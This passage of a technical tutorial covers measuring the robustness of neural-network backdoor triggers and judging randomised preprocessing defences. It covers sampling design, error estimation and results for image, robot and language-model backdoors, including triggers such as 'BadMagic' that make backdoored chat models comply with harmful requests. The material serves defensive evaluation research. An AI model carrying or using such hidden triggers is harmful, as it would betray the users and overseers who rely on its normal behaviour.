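Li and colleagues published the numbers for such a curve. They added Gaussian noise to CIFAR-10 images and tested two backdoors in a ResNet-34 network. One used a *BadNets* square, and the other used a faint symmetrical pattern from the label-consistent attack, which leaves all the training labels correct.

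| Standard deviation of noise (pixel scale 0–255) | *BadNets*: clean accuracy | *BadNets*: success rate | Label-consistent: clean accuracy | Label-consistent: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94.1% | 100% | 93.1% | 98.7% |
| 5 | 91.2% | 100% | 90.9% | 98.7% |
| 10 | 79.8% | 100% | 81.9% | 99.1% |
| 15 | 58.1% | 100% | 65.1% | 99.4% |
| 20 | 36.4% | 100% | 44.6% | 99.6% |

As the noise gets heavier, the classifier becomes wrong on most ordinary images long before either backdoor is affected. No one would use such a classifier, so the triggers' robustness to heavy noise matters little in practice. Identifying the relevant severity range requires the clean-accuracy curve as well as the success rates.

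It also lets a tester compare families whose parameters have different units, by measuring how far *R* falls for a given loss of clean accuracy. In the *BadNets* network, noise of 5 lowered clean accuracy by 2.9 points and a moderate random change of hue lowered it by 2.5, but neither reduced the success rate. Mirroring lowered clean accuracy by half a point and reduced the success rate to 0.8%.

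Readers can also use a curve to calculate *R* for conditions of their own. If severity varies independently of the input, with probability density *p*(θ), then

$$R = \int R(\theta)\,p(\theta)\,d\theta$$

For example, if a camera works in mild conditions 90% of the time and severe conditions 10% of the time, *R* is 0.9 times the mild value plus 0.1 times the severe value. Someone with a different camera can change the weights without repeating the experiment.

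The severity axis needs a careful label, because a setting may be the maximum of a random range rather than the size of each change. Li and colleagues varied brightness with a standard software function that, at a maximum change of 0.4, multiplies brightness by a random factor between 0.6 and 1.4. The measured success rate is therefore an average over mild and severe changes, and over dimming and brightening. At that setting, the label-consistent attack's success rate fell from 98.7% to 92.6%. If brightening did no harm, as in the experiment with the grey square, the success rate on dimmed images must have averaged about 86.5%. Separate curves for dimming and brightening would test this.

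### Matching the perturbation to the input

Shifts and blurs make sense for photographs, but other inputs vary in other ways. An extreme case is the hardware-triggered backdoor, in which a model gives a chosen image one label on one type of graphics processor and a different label on another. Different types of processor add long lists of numbers in different orders, so their rounding errors differ slightly. The attacker moves the boundary between two labels so close to the chosen image that these differences determine the label.

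A useful test of such a backdoor needs noise almost as small as the rounding errors. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* measured noise in units in the last place (ULPs), the gaps between neighbouring numbers that the computer can represent. The backdoors remained effective under uniform noise of up to about 1,000 ULPs and failed rapidly beyond that. In the common 32-bit format, 1,000 ULPs is about 0.00006 for a pixel value between 0.5 and 1, and one step on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels is about 65 times larger. The mildest noise in the table above would therefore be hundreds of times too strong for this test, while noise of 1,000 ULPs would almost never disturb a *BadNets* square.

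The paper counts a success whenever the two processors disagree, whichever labels they give, so its success rate is similar to *R* but not the same quantity. Some of the relevant variation comes from how the images are processed rather than from the input, because processors often handle several images together in a batch, and the batch size can change the order of the additions. Depending on the model, the hardware and the batch size, the success rate stayed near 100% or fell to around 50%, 20% or almost zero.

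For a robot, the input may be a list of measurements, such as joint angles and speeds. Dai, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *TrojanTO*, attacked trajectory optimisation models, which choose a robot's next action from its recent states and actions and the total reward it is meant to achieve. The trigger adds a fixed amount δ*ⱼ* to each of three measurements. To test its robustness, Dai and colleagues multiplied each amount by a separate random factor:

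$$\delta_j \;\rightarrow\; (1+\eta_j)\,\delta_j, \qquad \eta_j \sim \text{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\, \epsilon)$$

With ε at 10%, the success rate fell from 98.0% to 77.7% for a simulated two-legged walker and from 89.5% to 87.0% for a one-legged hopper, and it stayed at 100% for a running robot. The 10% is the most that each amount could change, and the average change was 5%.

Multiplicative noise on the trigger is a reasonable model of an attacker who can't reproduce the trigger exactly, but not of a faulty sensor, which would also disturb the rest of the robot's state and might add an error whose size doesn't depend on the trigger's. The result may also depend on the target action, which in this test was at the limit of the robot's range of movement. When Dai and colleagues compared targets using a simpler backdoor, the walker reached that action 99.3% of the time but an action in the middle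 of the range only 11.0% of the time. The other targets may therefore be less robust to noise.

Suitable perturbations for text are changes of case, spacing, position and wording. In *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) studied a vision-language-action model, which controls a robot arm using camera images, joint positions and a written instruction. Their backdoor requires both a small offset in the joint positions and the tag [DISRUPT] at the end of the instruction. They kept the offset fixed and altered the tag.

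| Change to the tag | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| Lower case | 69% |
| Spaces inside the brackets | 69% |
| Moved to the middle of the instruction | 52% |
| Moved to the start of the instruction | 20% |
| Replaced by KEY, STOP or T3 in brackets | 48%, 32% and 10% |
| Replaced by a paraphrase such as "attack now" | 0% |

The value of *R* depends on how often each change occurs. If half of the tags are exact, a quarter are in lower case and a quarter have extra spaces, *R* is 68%. If the tag is equally likely to appear at the start, middle or end, *R* is 46%. If every tag is replaced by a paraphrase, *R* is zero. The model seems to have learned the tag's format and some of its spelling, but not its meaning. Because the robot's output is continuous, *R* also depends on how close an action must be to the malicious one to count as a success. When Syeda and Elmahallawy doubled the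 tolerance from one standard deviation to two, the success rate for the exact tag rose from 44% to 83%.

Backdoored chat models appear to be less sensitive to the trigger's position. In *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning*, Li, Han and colleagues (2026) inserted triggers at the start, middle or end of 50 harmful requests and counted how often the model complied. They conclude that position has little effect, but their results support this for only some of the backdoors.

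| Model | Trigger | Start | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | "BadMagic" | 70% | 68% | 56% |
| Llama-2-7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 66% | 60% | 18% |
| Llama-2-7B | "Current year: 2024" | 66% | 66% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "BadMagic" | 50% | 34% | 46% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Discussing OpenAI" | 38% | 44% | 18% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | "Current year: 2024" | 58% | 34% | 48% |

With 50 requests in each cell, differences of about ten points could easily be chance, but the fall from 66% to 18% could not. The same trigger also did worst at the end of the request in the other model. The robot is probably sensitive to the tag's position for the same reason that position matters for the *BadNets* square. The tag never moved during training, because every poisoned instruction ended with it and each dataset used one fixed sentence as its instruction. The chat models learned from varied requests, which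 may have made the trigger depend less on its position.

Incomplete triggers often worked on the chat models too. On Llama-2, "BadMag" succeeded 66% of the time and "Bad" 34%, compared with 70% for the full word. Drawing on *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026), Microsoft reported in February 2026 that partial, corrupted or approximate triggers can activate language-model backdoors at high rates. For text, a tester should therefore include shortened and misspelled triggers in the distribution if users or software could plausibly produce them, and should report the success rate for each type of change as well as the average.

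### Perturbations that give misleading results

One common error is to report a fixed transformation as if it were random. The *BadNets* success rate of 1.1% after mirroring, for example, applies only if the program mirrors every image. A program that mirrors each image with probability one half would leave the other half of the triggers untouched, and *R* would be

$$R = \tfrac{1}{2}(100\%) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1.1\%) \approx 50.6\%$$

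The same error can occur by accident if a test script draws one random shift and applies it to the whole test set. The result is ASR*ₛ* for that shift. To estimate *R*, the script must draw a new shift for each altered copy of each image.

An alteration can also miss the trigger altogether. Mirroring had almost no effect on the label-consistent attack, because its pattern is symmetrical. If *M* is the mirroring operation, then

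$$M(A(x)) = A(M(x))$$

Mirroring the triggered image gives the same result as adding an intact trigger to a mirrored picture. The high success rate therefore shows only that the trigger works on mirrored pictures, not that it would survive a shift. Brightening also can't change a square that is already pure white, and converting text to lower case can't change a trigger made of digits. Before running the model, a tester can compare *S*(*A*(*x*)), where the trigger is added after the alteration, with *A*(*S*(*x*)), where it is added before, for a sample of images and random draws of the alteration. If the two are nearly always identical, the alteration is not disturbing the trigger.

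At the other extreme, an alteration can be so strong that the model fails on everything. *R* usually falls in this case, and the tester may wrongly conclude that the alteration disabled only the backdoor. But *R* can also stay high if the alteration itself pushes predictions toward the target label. *APEX* (2026) added increasing noise to the activations (the numbers a network computes internally) of backdoored image classifiers. As the noise grew, the predictions of one type of model first became concentrated on the target class and then partly spread out again. If noise on the input has a similar effect, a model may return the target label for a noisy image with or without a trigger.

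The way to check is to apply the same alterations to non-target inputs without the trigger and measure how often the model returns the target label:

$$B(\theta) = \Pr\big[f(S_\theta(x)) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big]$$

In the noise experiment, the *BadNets* network had a success rate of 100% even when its clean accuracy was 36.4%. With ten equally common classes, a network with that clean accuracy could label up to 71% of the untriggered non-deer images "deer". The trigger could therefore account for anywhere from 29 to 100 points of the success rate, and *B* is needed to determine how many.

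Measuring *B* also shows when the alteration itself has become a trigger. Li and colleagues foresaw this problem when they trained backdoors on randomly shrunk images with black borders. If only the poisoned images had borders, the network might learn to label any image with a black border "deer". The backdoor would then appear robust to shrinking even if the square had no effect. They therefore applied the same random transformations to the clean training images.

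## Averaging over inputs and estimating the error

After choosing a perturbation distribution, a tester can estimate *R* by running the model on randomly altered copies of triggered inputs. Most mistakes come from deciding what to average over and how to calculate the margin of error. An estimate from 5,000 model runs can be as precise as one from 5,000 independent trials or only about 150, depending on how the tester divides the runs between images and alterations.

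### The sampling procedure

The tester fixes the model, the trigger, the target label and the perturbation distribution, and then takes three steps:

1. Draw *n* inputs at random from those whose correct label is not *t*, and add the trigger to each.
2. For each triggered input, draw *m* new alterations, apply each one to a separate copy, and run the model on the copies.
3. Record *y<sub>ij</sub>* = 1 if the model returns *t* for copy *j* of input *i*, and 0 if it doesn't.

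The share of ones for each input estimates its *R_x*, and the mean of those shares estimates *R*:

$$\hat R_{x_i} = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} y_{ij}, \qquad \hat R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \hat R_{x_i}$$

The hats mark estimates, which differ from the true values because *n* and *m* are finite.

The inputs should come from the population the attacker would use. A random sample of test images is suitable if the trigger could appear on anything, but if the attacker only wants to put stickers on stop signs, the tester should sample stop signs.

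Each input also needs its own random alterations. If a script makes 50 random decisions about mirroring and reuses them for every image, it could easily mirror each image 20 or 30 times instead of 25. For the *BadNets* trigger that mirroring disables, the estimate of *R* would then be about 60% or 41% instead of 50.6%, and adding images would not correct the error. If the script makes new decisions for every image, these errors mostly cancel.

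### What the average leaves fixed

This procedure averages over alterations and inputs but keeps the trigger, target class and trained model fixed. A tester can also average over any of these three to get a result that applies more widely.

| Level | What the tester draws again | What the result then covers |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation draws | The random alteration | Other alterations from the same distribution |
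| Inputs | The image | Other images from the same population |
| Trigger patterns | The pattern that switches the backdoor on | Other triggers made by the same method |
| Target classes | The label the attacker wants | Other goals the attacker might have |
| Trained models | The random numbers used in training | Other models trained on the same data |

Someone deciding what to do about one suspect model needs only the first two levels, because the attacker has already fixed the other three. A general claim about an attack or a defence requires all five, and covering the last three usually means training more models.

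Testing a single target can be misleading. Across 50 target bird species, CAT+'s success rate ranged from 0.03% to 95.11%, with a mean of 34.0% and a median of 22.8%. In their main results, Lai and colleagues report 93.0% for species 0, their default target, which had the second-highest rate.

The default target also exaggerates the advantage of CAT+ over the simpler CAT. CAT+ led by almost 34 percentage points for species 0, but across the 50 species it did better on 26 and worse on 24. Its average lead was 2.8 points, with a standard error (the typical size of the error due to sampling) of about 5 points. These results are weak evidence that CAT+ is the stronger attack on a typical species.

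The differences between species may not be due to the target alone. CAT+ chooses trigger concepts to suit the target, and each target needs a newly trained model, so the target, trigger and model all change together. To separate their effects, a tester would have to train several models for each target and try more than one trigger.

*Quiet Triggers, Loud Footprints* (Tajalli, Berendsen and colleagues, 2026) varied the target class and the training run separately for four attacks on CIFAR-10. Switching between three target classes changed the attack success rate by less than one percentage point. Training with five different random seeds changed it by less than half a point for three of the attacks. For the fourth, WaNet, whose trigger is a slight warp of the image, the rate ranged from 63.6% to 99.8% across seeds. A test of one WaNet model on 9,000 images would have a standard error of about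 half a point or less, but another model trained on the same data might score 36 points lower.

Other attacks vary in similar ways. *Clean-Label Physical Backdoor Attacks with Data Distillation* (2024), which leaves the training labels correct, reports that the success rate can be high in one training run and far lower in another with identical data. In *Backdoor Smoothing*, Grosse, Lee and colleagues (2020) trained 12 CIFAR-10 networks on each of two triggers. All 12 networks trained on the larger trigger learned it well, but four of the 12 trained on the smaller one did no better than random guessing on triggered images. *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) attributes some of the spread in its attack's success rate to randomness in the trigger itself.

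A tester who has trained several models should report *R* for each model as well as the average. If the models differ as much as the WaNet ones did, the standard error of that average depends mainly on the number of models.

### Two backdoors with the same average

Suppose Backdoor A has *R_x* = 0.6 on every input, while Backdoor B has *R_x* = 1.0 on half of the inputs and 0.2 on the other half. Both have *R* = 0.6. An attacker can never be sure that Backdoor A's trigger will work, but can rely on Backdoor B's if they know which inputs have *R_x* = 1.0. The difference also matters for a majority vote, which depends on whether *R_x* for each input is above or below one half.

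Real inputs differ in how easily a backdoor affects them. *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* reports an experiment that gradually shifted the network's internal representation of each of 100 CIFAR-10 images in the direction that a *BadNets* trigger would move it. The average probability of the target label rose from about 7% with no shift to nearly 100% with the full shift. The probability was similar across images at both ends, but varied widely between about 30% and 70% of the full shift. An alteration that partly damages a trigger may leave images in this middle range, so *R_x* probably varies most when *R* is neither very high nor very low.

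Testers should therefore report the spread of *R_x* as well as its mean. The minimum, the 10th percentile, the median and the 90th percentile are usually enough. For Backdoor A all four are 0.6, whereas for Backdoor B the minimum and 10th percentile are 0.2 and the 90th percentile is 1.0. Testers can also use a box plot, as Grosse and colleagues did to show the quartiles and outliers of a related measure across a batch of images.

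The estimated minimum tends to be too low. With 50 draws per input, the estimates of *R_x* for Backdoor A have a standard deviation of 0.07, so the lowest of 100 estimates will typically be around 0.43, even though every true value is 0.6. The tester can check for this by rerunning the lowest-scoring inputs with new alterations. Estimates that were low by chance will move back towards 0.6, while those for inputs on which the trigger really is unreliable will stay low. The minimum also tends to fall as *n* grows, so testers should always report the number of inputs with it.

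### The standard error of *R*

The estimate of *R* has two sources of error, because a different sample of inputs would have a different average *R_x*, and different alterations of the same inputs would produce different labels. Consider one randomly chosen input. Given that input, the *m* results are independent trials with probability *R_x*, so their average has mean *R_x* and variance *R_x*(1 − *R_x*)/*m*. The law of total variance adds the variance of the mean to the mean of the variance:

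$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R_x) = \mathrm{Var}(R_x) + \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_x(1-R_x)]}{m}$$

The estimate of *R* is the average of *n* independent values of this kind, so its variance is smaller by a factor of *n*:

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat R) = \frac{\mathrm{Var}(R_x)}{n} + \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_x(1-R_x)]}{nm}$$

The standard error is the square root of this variance. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) use the same decomposition for tests of language models, with questions in place of triggered inputs and repeated answers to one question in place of repeated alterations.

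For Backdoor B, *R_x* is always 0.4 away from its mean of 0.6, so Var(*R_x*) = 0.4² = 0.16. The quantity *R_x*(1 − *R_x*) is 0 on the half of the inputs where the trigger always works and 0.16 on the other half, which averages 0.08. With 100 inputs and 50 draws for each,

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{0.16}{100} + \frac{0.08}{5000}} = \sqrt{0.001616} \approx 0.040$$

A tester who treats all 5,000 results as independent would instead calculate

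$$\sqrt{\frac{0.6 \times 0.4}{5000}} \approx 0.007$$

This is nearly six times too small. The mistake is easy to make because the two variance terms always add up to the variance of a single trial:

$$R(1-R) = \mathrm{Var}(R_x) + \mathbb{E}[R_x(1-R_x)]$$

For Backdoor B this is 0.24 = 0.16 + 0.08. The shortcut divides the whole 0.24 by 5,000, but the 0.16 comes from differences between inputs, and the test has only 100 inputs. For Backdoor A, Var(*R_x*) is zero and the shortcut is correct. A tester doesn't know in advance which kind of backdoor the model has, so the full calculation is safer.

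In practice, there is no need to estimate the two terms separately. The *n* estimates of *R_x* already vary for both reasons, so the tester can divide their standard deviation by the square root of *n*:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{SE}} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\hat R_{x_i} - \hat R\big)^2}$$

Miller recommends this method for repeated answers and warns against pooling them. He also reports that on DROP, a reading test with many questions about each passage, accounting for the grouping of questions by passage raised the standard error from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

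Inputs can be related in the same way. Wenger and colleagues took thousands of photographs of only ten volunteers. If a trigger works better on some faces than on others, photographs of the same person are not independent. The tester should then average the results for each person before applying the formula, which gives a sample size of ten for a claim about people in general.

A tester can also find the standard error by bootstrapping, which means drawing new samples from the existing results, with replacement, and measuring how much the estimate varies between samples. Each new sample must be made of whole inputs, each with all of its alterations. Tajalli and colleagues followed the same principle when they compared 76 configurations of ten attacks. They resampled whole attacks because configurations of the same attack share a trigger and an implementation. For two of their averages, the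 95% interval included zero when they resampled attacks, but would have excluded it if they had resampled configurations independently.

### More inputs or more draws

The number of inputs, *n*, divides both terms of the variance, while the number of draws, *m*, divides only the second. The standard errors for the two backdoors show the effect:

| Inputs × draws per input | Model runs | Backdoor A | Backdoor B |
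|---|---|---|---|
| 100 × 1 | 100 | 0.049 | 0.049 |
| 100 × 50 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.040 |
| 100 × 500 | 50,000 | 0.002 | 0.040 |
| 1,000 × 5 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.013 |
| 5,000 × 1 | 5,000 | 0.007 | 0.007 |

For a fixed number of runs, testing many inputs with one draw each estimates *R* at least as well as testing fewer inputs with repeated draws. A tester who has plenty of images and only needs *R* should therefore add inputs rather than draws.

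More draws are worthwhile in two situations. One is when the tester wants the distribution of *R_x*, since a single draw can't distinguish an input that works 60% of the time from one that always works. The other is when inputs are scarce or expensive, as they are if someone has to place a physical trigger in each scene and photograph it. If a new input costs *c* times as much as a new draw, the number of draws per input that gives the smallest standard error for a given budget is

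$$m^* = \sqrt{c \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[R_x(1-R_x)]}{\mathrm{Var}(R_x)}}$$

For Backdoor B, if each photograph uses as much of the budget as 50 draws, the best number of draws per photograph is √(50 × 0.08/0.16) = 5. For Backdoor A, the denominator is zero, so the tester should use one photograph and the rest of the budget for draws.

A small pilot with at least two draws per input is enough to estimate both terms. The average of *R̂_x*(1 − *R̂_x*), multiplied by *m*/(*m* − 1) to correct for bias, estimates the term for the draws. Dividing this estimate by *m* and subtracting the result from the observed variance of *R̂_x* gives an estimate of Var(*R_x*). If this second estimate is negative, the inputs differ by too little for the pilot to detect.

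Extra draws help little once the second term is much smaller than the first. If *R_x* were spread evenly between 0 and 1, Miller's calculation implies that using two draws instead of one would reduce the variance of the estimate by a third, and using four would reduce it by half. No number of draws could reduce it by more than two-thirds. For Backdoor B, the limit is one-third.

Wang found that sampling several answers to each question often helps when comparing two language models on the same questions, because randomness in the answers usually adds more noise than the choice of questions. This may not be true for backdoors. If an alteration almost always disables the trigger on some images and almost never does on others, most of the noise will come from the choice of images.

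### A Bayesian interval for the activation probability

The standard error is unreliable when there are few trials or the success rate is close to 0% or 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) reports simulations in which the usual 95% interval, 1.96 standard errors on either side of the estimate, contained the true value only 92.5% of the time with 100 independent questions, and less often with fewer. If every trial succeeds, the calculated standard error is zero, which would imply that the probability is known exactly.

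The Bayesian interval that Lai and colleagues derive in an appendix avoids this problem. It starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of the activation probability seem plausible before the test. They use a Beta distribution, a family of curves on the range from 0 to 1 with two adjustable parameters, α and β. After *k* activations in *N* independent trials, Bayes' theorem gives another Beta distribution:

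$$\text{Beta}(\alpha,\beta) \;\rightarrow\; \text{Beta}(\alpha+k,\; \beta+N-k)$$

A 95% interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the new distribution.

Suppose the trigger activates in 45 of 50 trials. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), treats every activation probability as equally plausible. Updating it with these results gives Beta(46, 6), which has a mean of 46/52, or 88.5%, and a 95% interval of 78.6% to 95.6%. The usual method gives an interval of 81.7% to 98.3%, which is symmetrical around 90% and probably too high at both ends. Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian interval with a uniform prior performed well even in small samples. They also recommend the Wilson interval, a non-Bayesian alternative included in standard statistics software.

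The interval's meaning depends on how the 50 trials were chosen. If each trial used a different, randomly chosen image and a new alteration, the trials are independent and the interval is for *R*. If all 50 used the same image, the interval is for *R_x* on that image alone. Those trials are independent once the image is fixed, but how easy or hard that image is affects all of them, so they provide almost no information about other images.

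With backdoor B, for example, 50 trials on a single image give a 95% interval that excludes the true *R* of 60%. If the image comes from the half where the trigger works better, all 50 trials succeed and the interval is 93.0% to nearly 100%. If it comes from the other half, about ten succeed and the interval is about 11% to 33%.

Using more images does not solve the problem if the tester still pools the results. With 100 images and 50 draws each, Backdoor B would activate about 3,000 times in 5,000, and the Beta formula would give an interval of about 58.6% to 61.4%. The real standard error is 4 points, so an interval this narrow would contain the true *R* only about a quarter of the time. The appendix by Lai and colleagues assumes that every trial is independent, so it covers only tests with one draw per input.

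For repeated draws on a small number of inputs, Bowyer and colleagues suggest a model with two levels. They developed it for groups of related questions, but a triggered input with its alterations has the same structure. In the present notation, each input receives its own activation probability from a Beta distribution centred on *R*, and that probability then governs its draws:

$$R_x \sim \text{Beta}\big(dR,\; d(1-R)\big), \qquad y_{ij} \sim \text{Bernoulli}(R_{x_i})$$

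The parameter *d* measures how similar *R_x* is across inputs. As *d* increases, every *R_x* approaches *R*, as with Backdoor A. Backdoor B has the same variance as a model with *d* = 0.5. Software estimates *R* and *d* together, so the interval widens when *R_x* varies more between inputs. In simulations, intervals that ignored the grouping were too narrow, and even the standard correction for grouping was unreliable in small samples.

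### When every draw succeeds

If a trigger works on all *m* alterations of one input, the estimate of *R_x* is 100%, but rare failures remain possible. Let *q* be the true probability of failure. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *q*)*ᵐ*, and the largest *q* for which this chance is still at least 5% satisfies

$$(1-q)^m = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/m} \approx \frac{3}{m}$$

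The 3 comes from −ln 0.05 = 2.996. After 50 successes in a row, the tester can be 95% confident that the trigger fails on no more than about 6% of alterations of that input. Showing that *R_x* is at least 0.99 with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. Similarly, if a defence keeps the trigger from activating in all 300 draws, the tester can be 95% confident that *R_x* is at most about 1%.

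The error estimate for *R* should use the number of inputs as its sample size. Suppose a test runs 50 draws on each of 100 inputs, and all 5,000 runs succeed. The cautious lower bound on *R* is then 1 − 3/100, or 97%. If the trigger never worked on 3% of inputs and always worked on the rest, a sample of 100 inputs would still have about a 5% chance of including none of the failures. A bound of 1 − 3/5,000, or 99.94%, would be wrong here but valid for a test with one draw on each of 5,000 inputs.

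### The number of draws in published work

Grosse and colleagues added Gaussian noise to images and calculated the entropy of the resulting labels, which is zero if the label never changes and highest if all labels are equally common. They settled on 250 draws per image after finding that the average entropy and its spread across images changed little from about that number onwards. Xiang and colleagues used 1,024 draws per image in their backdoor detector. Their theorem about the detector depends on the smallest *R_x* among the images tested.

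| Draws per input | Largest standard error of *R_x* | 95% bound on failures if none occur |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 7.1 points | 5.8% |
| 250 | 3.2 points | 1.2% |
| 1,024 | 1.6 points | 0.3% |

The largest standard error occurs when *R_x* is 0.5. To halve it, a tester needs four times as many draws.

The finding that 250 draws are enough does not transfer directly to *R_x*, because Grosse and colleagues measured entropy on clean images. With few draws, the estimated entropy tends to be too low because rare labels don't appear, which may be why their estimate rose as they added draws. *R_x* is a simple proportion, so its estimate is correct on average for any number of draws, and the number needed depends only on the precision the tester needs.

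Neither number guarantees a good estimate of *R*. The detector by Xiang and colleagues uses one image from each class, so CIFAR-10 requires ten images and 10,240 runs of the model. That is reasonable for a detector, but estimating *R* for Backdoor B from ten random images would give a standard error of almost 13 points.

A tester who wants both the average and the spread can do two sets of runs. Running 5,000 images once each would estimate *R* for Backdoor B with a standard error of 0.7 points. Running 100 of those images another 50 times each would then clearly separate the two groups, because the estimates would fall mostly between 0.1 and 0.3 for the weaker group and would all be exactly 1 for the stronger group.

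## Judging a defence that randomises its inputs

Randomised preprocessing alters every input at random before it reaches the model. Measuring *R* also involves randomly altering triggered inputs, so when the alterations are the defence's own, *R* is the attack success rate with the defence running. A low *R* means that the trigger seldom works, but the defended model may still give wrong answers. *R* can also be a poor guide to a defence that takes a majority vote over several altered copies of an input.

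### The success rate that remains

Suppose a defender places a program in front of the model *f* that draws a new alteration *S* for each incoming input. The program and the model together behave like a single model, *f*(*S*(·)). The attacker adds the trigger before the input arrives, so the defended model's attack success rate is

$$\text{ASR}_{\text{defended}} = \Pr\big[f(S(A(x))) = t \;\big|\; y \neq t\big] = R$$

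This is the definition of *R* with the target class left out, so the remaining success rate equals *R* and has the same standard error.

It is tempting to read 1 − *R* as the share of triggered inputs that the defence has rescued, but some of those inputs may get a different wrong label. If a backdoor turns stop signs into speed-limit signs and the defended model calls them parking signs, *R* is zero and the car still doesn't stop. A tester therefore needs three more quantities alongside *R*:

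| Quantity | Inputs | Share that the defended model labels | Ideal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| *R* | Triggered, non-target | As the target | Equal to *B* |
| *Q*, recovered accuracy | Triggered, non-target | Correctly | Equal to *C* |
| *C*, clean accuracy | Ordinary | Correctly | No lower than without the defence |
| *B*, baseline | Ordinary, non-target | As the target | No higher than without the defence |

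A useless defence shows why all four measures matter. Suppose the program replaces every CIFAR-10 image with a blank one, so the trigger has no effect, and the model labels blank images "cat". If the target is "deer", *R* is 0%, which looks perfect, but *C* is 10% and *Q* is 11%, because the model is right only about the cats. If the model labels blank images "deer" instead, *R* and *B* are both 100%.

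Some of the loss in clean accuracy may have nothing to do with the backdoor. *TARE* (2026) recommends comparing the loss with that of a "never-poisoned twin", a comparable model trained without the attack. If random shifts lower the accuracy of both models by four points, the loss comes from shifting the images. A defender who only suspects a backdoor should expect that loss whether or not the suspicion is correct.

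### Flip and ShrinkPad

In 2020, Li and colleagues proposed mirroring (Flip) and shrinking with random placement (ShrinkPad) as defences for people who can't retrain or inspect a model. Each cell below gives clean accuracy followed by attack success rate. ShrinkPad-4 shrinks the image by four pixels.

| Network and trigger | No defence | Flip | ShrinkPad-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, *BadNets* | 91.9% / 100% | 91.0% / 1.1% | 87.6% / 1.6% |
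| VGG-19, label-consistent | 91.3% / 95.6% | 90.5% / 95.7% | 87.5% / 3.7% |
| ResNet-34, *BadNets* | 94.1% / 100% | 93.6% / 0.8% | 91.4% / 1.5% |
| ResNet-34, label-consistent | 93.1% / 98.7% | 92.3% / 98.8% | 89.9% / 4.8% |

Flip reduces clean accuracy less than ShrinkPad-4 does, but it failed against the symmetrical label-consistent trigger. ShrinkPad-4 worked against both triggers and reduced clean accuracy by about three to four points. Neither needs training, whereas Neural Cleanse, which reconstructs the trigger, took about 30,000 seconds on VGG-19.

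The small success rates that remain should be compared with *B*, which the paper's tables don't include but which can be roughly estimated from clean accuracy. With ShrinkPad-4, the VGG-19 *BadNets* model misclassifies 12.4% of ordinary images. If those errors are spread evenly over the nine wrong labels, the model labels about 1.4% of non-deer images "deer" without any trigger. The measured success rate is hardly higher, at 1.6%, so the trigger has probably stopped working almost entirely. The same estimate for Flip is 1.0%, against a measured 1.1%. For the label-consistent attack, ShrinkPad-4 leaves a success rate two to four percentage points above the estimate, so that trigger probably still works occasionally.

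The tables don't include *Q* either, but another experiment suggests that ShrinkPad usually restores the right label. Li and colleagues traced which parts of the network mattered most to its decisions on 100 images. After ShrinkPad, the network relied on much the same parts for triggered images as for clean ones.

Whether the defence is worth its cost depends on how often triggers arrive. Let *q* be the share of incoming images that carry the *BadNets* trigger, and suppose that VGG-19 with ShrinkPad-4 classifies 87.6% of them correctly, the same as for clean images. The defence then corrects 0.876*q* of all images and spoils a net 0.043(1 − *q*), so it reduces the total number of errors only if

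$$0.876\,q > 0.043\,(1-q), \qquad \text{or} \qquad q > 4.7\%$$

Few systems face attacks that often, but an error chosen by an attacker is usually worse than an ordinary one. If the attacker's error does 100 times as much harm, the defence is worthwhile once about one image in 2,300 carries the trigger.

### Stronger alterations and clean accuracy

Strengthening the alteration usually lowers *R* and *C* together. In *REFINE*, Chen, Shao and colleagues (2025) tested a *BadNets* model while varying the amount of padding in ShrinkPad and, in a second defence, the share of the image that is masked and then reconstructed. In both cases, attack success rate and clean accuracy fell as the alteration increased. The researchers attribute this to the defender not knowing the trigger. A defence that can't separate the trigger from the rest of the image has to alter everything, including the features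 the model needs to classify the image.

They also derive a limit on how much a defence can achieve while leaving those features alone. Let *F*(*x*) be the model's list of probabilities for *K* labels, *x̃* the altered input, and μ and μ̃ the distributions of the model's internal features before and after the alteration. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert F(x)-F(\tilde x)\rVert_2 \;\le\; 2\alpha\sqrt{K}\; W_1(\mu,\tilde\mu)$$

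where α depends on the alteration and *W*₁ is the Wasserstein distance, the smallest average distance by which one distribution would have to move to match the other. If the alteration barely moves the features of triggered images, the model's answers barely change and the backdoor keeps working. The inequality gives only an upper limit, so a large movement makes it possible for the trigger to fail but doesn't guarantee it.

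Chen and colleagues' own defence doesn't need to preserve the original features. It first shuffles the meaning of the model's outputs so that, for example, "ship" stands for "cat". It then trains a second network to redraw each image so that the backdoored model gives the correct answer under the new code. A redrawn cat no longer has to look like a cat to the model, so the second network can change the picture drastically. When they left out the shuffling, clean accuracy hardly changed, but the *BadNets* success rate rose from 0.7% to 70.8%.

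The next table compares this defence with ShrinkPad on CIFAR-10, again giving clean accuracy and then attack success rate.

| Attack | No defence | ShrinkPad | REFINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BadNets* | 91.2% / 100% | 84.5% / 13.4% | 90.4% / 0.8% |
| Blended pattern | 91.0% / 100% | 84.0% / 5.9% | 89.9% / 1.7% |
| WaNet (slight warp) | 91.2% / 100% | 84.5% / 34.8% | 90.3% / 1.0% |
| BATT (rotation) | 92.5% / 100% | 86.1% / 100% | 90.5% / 1.2% |

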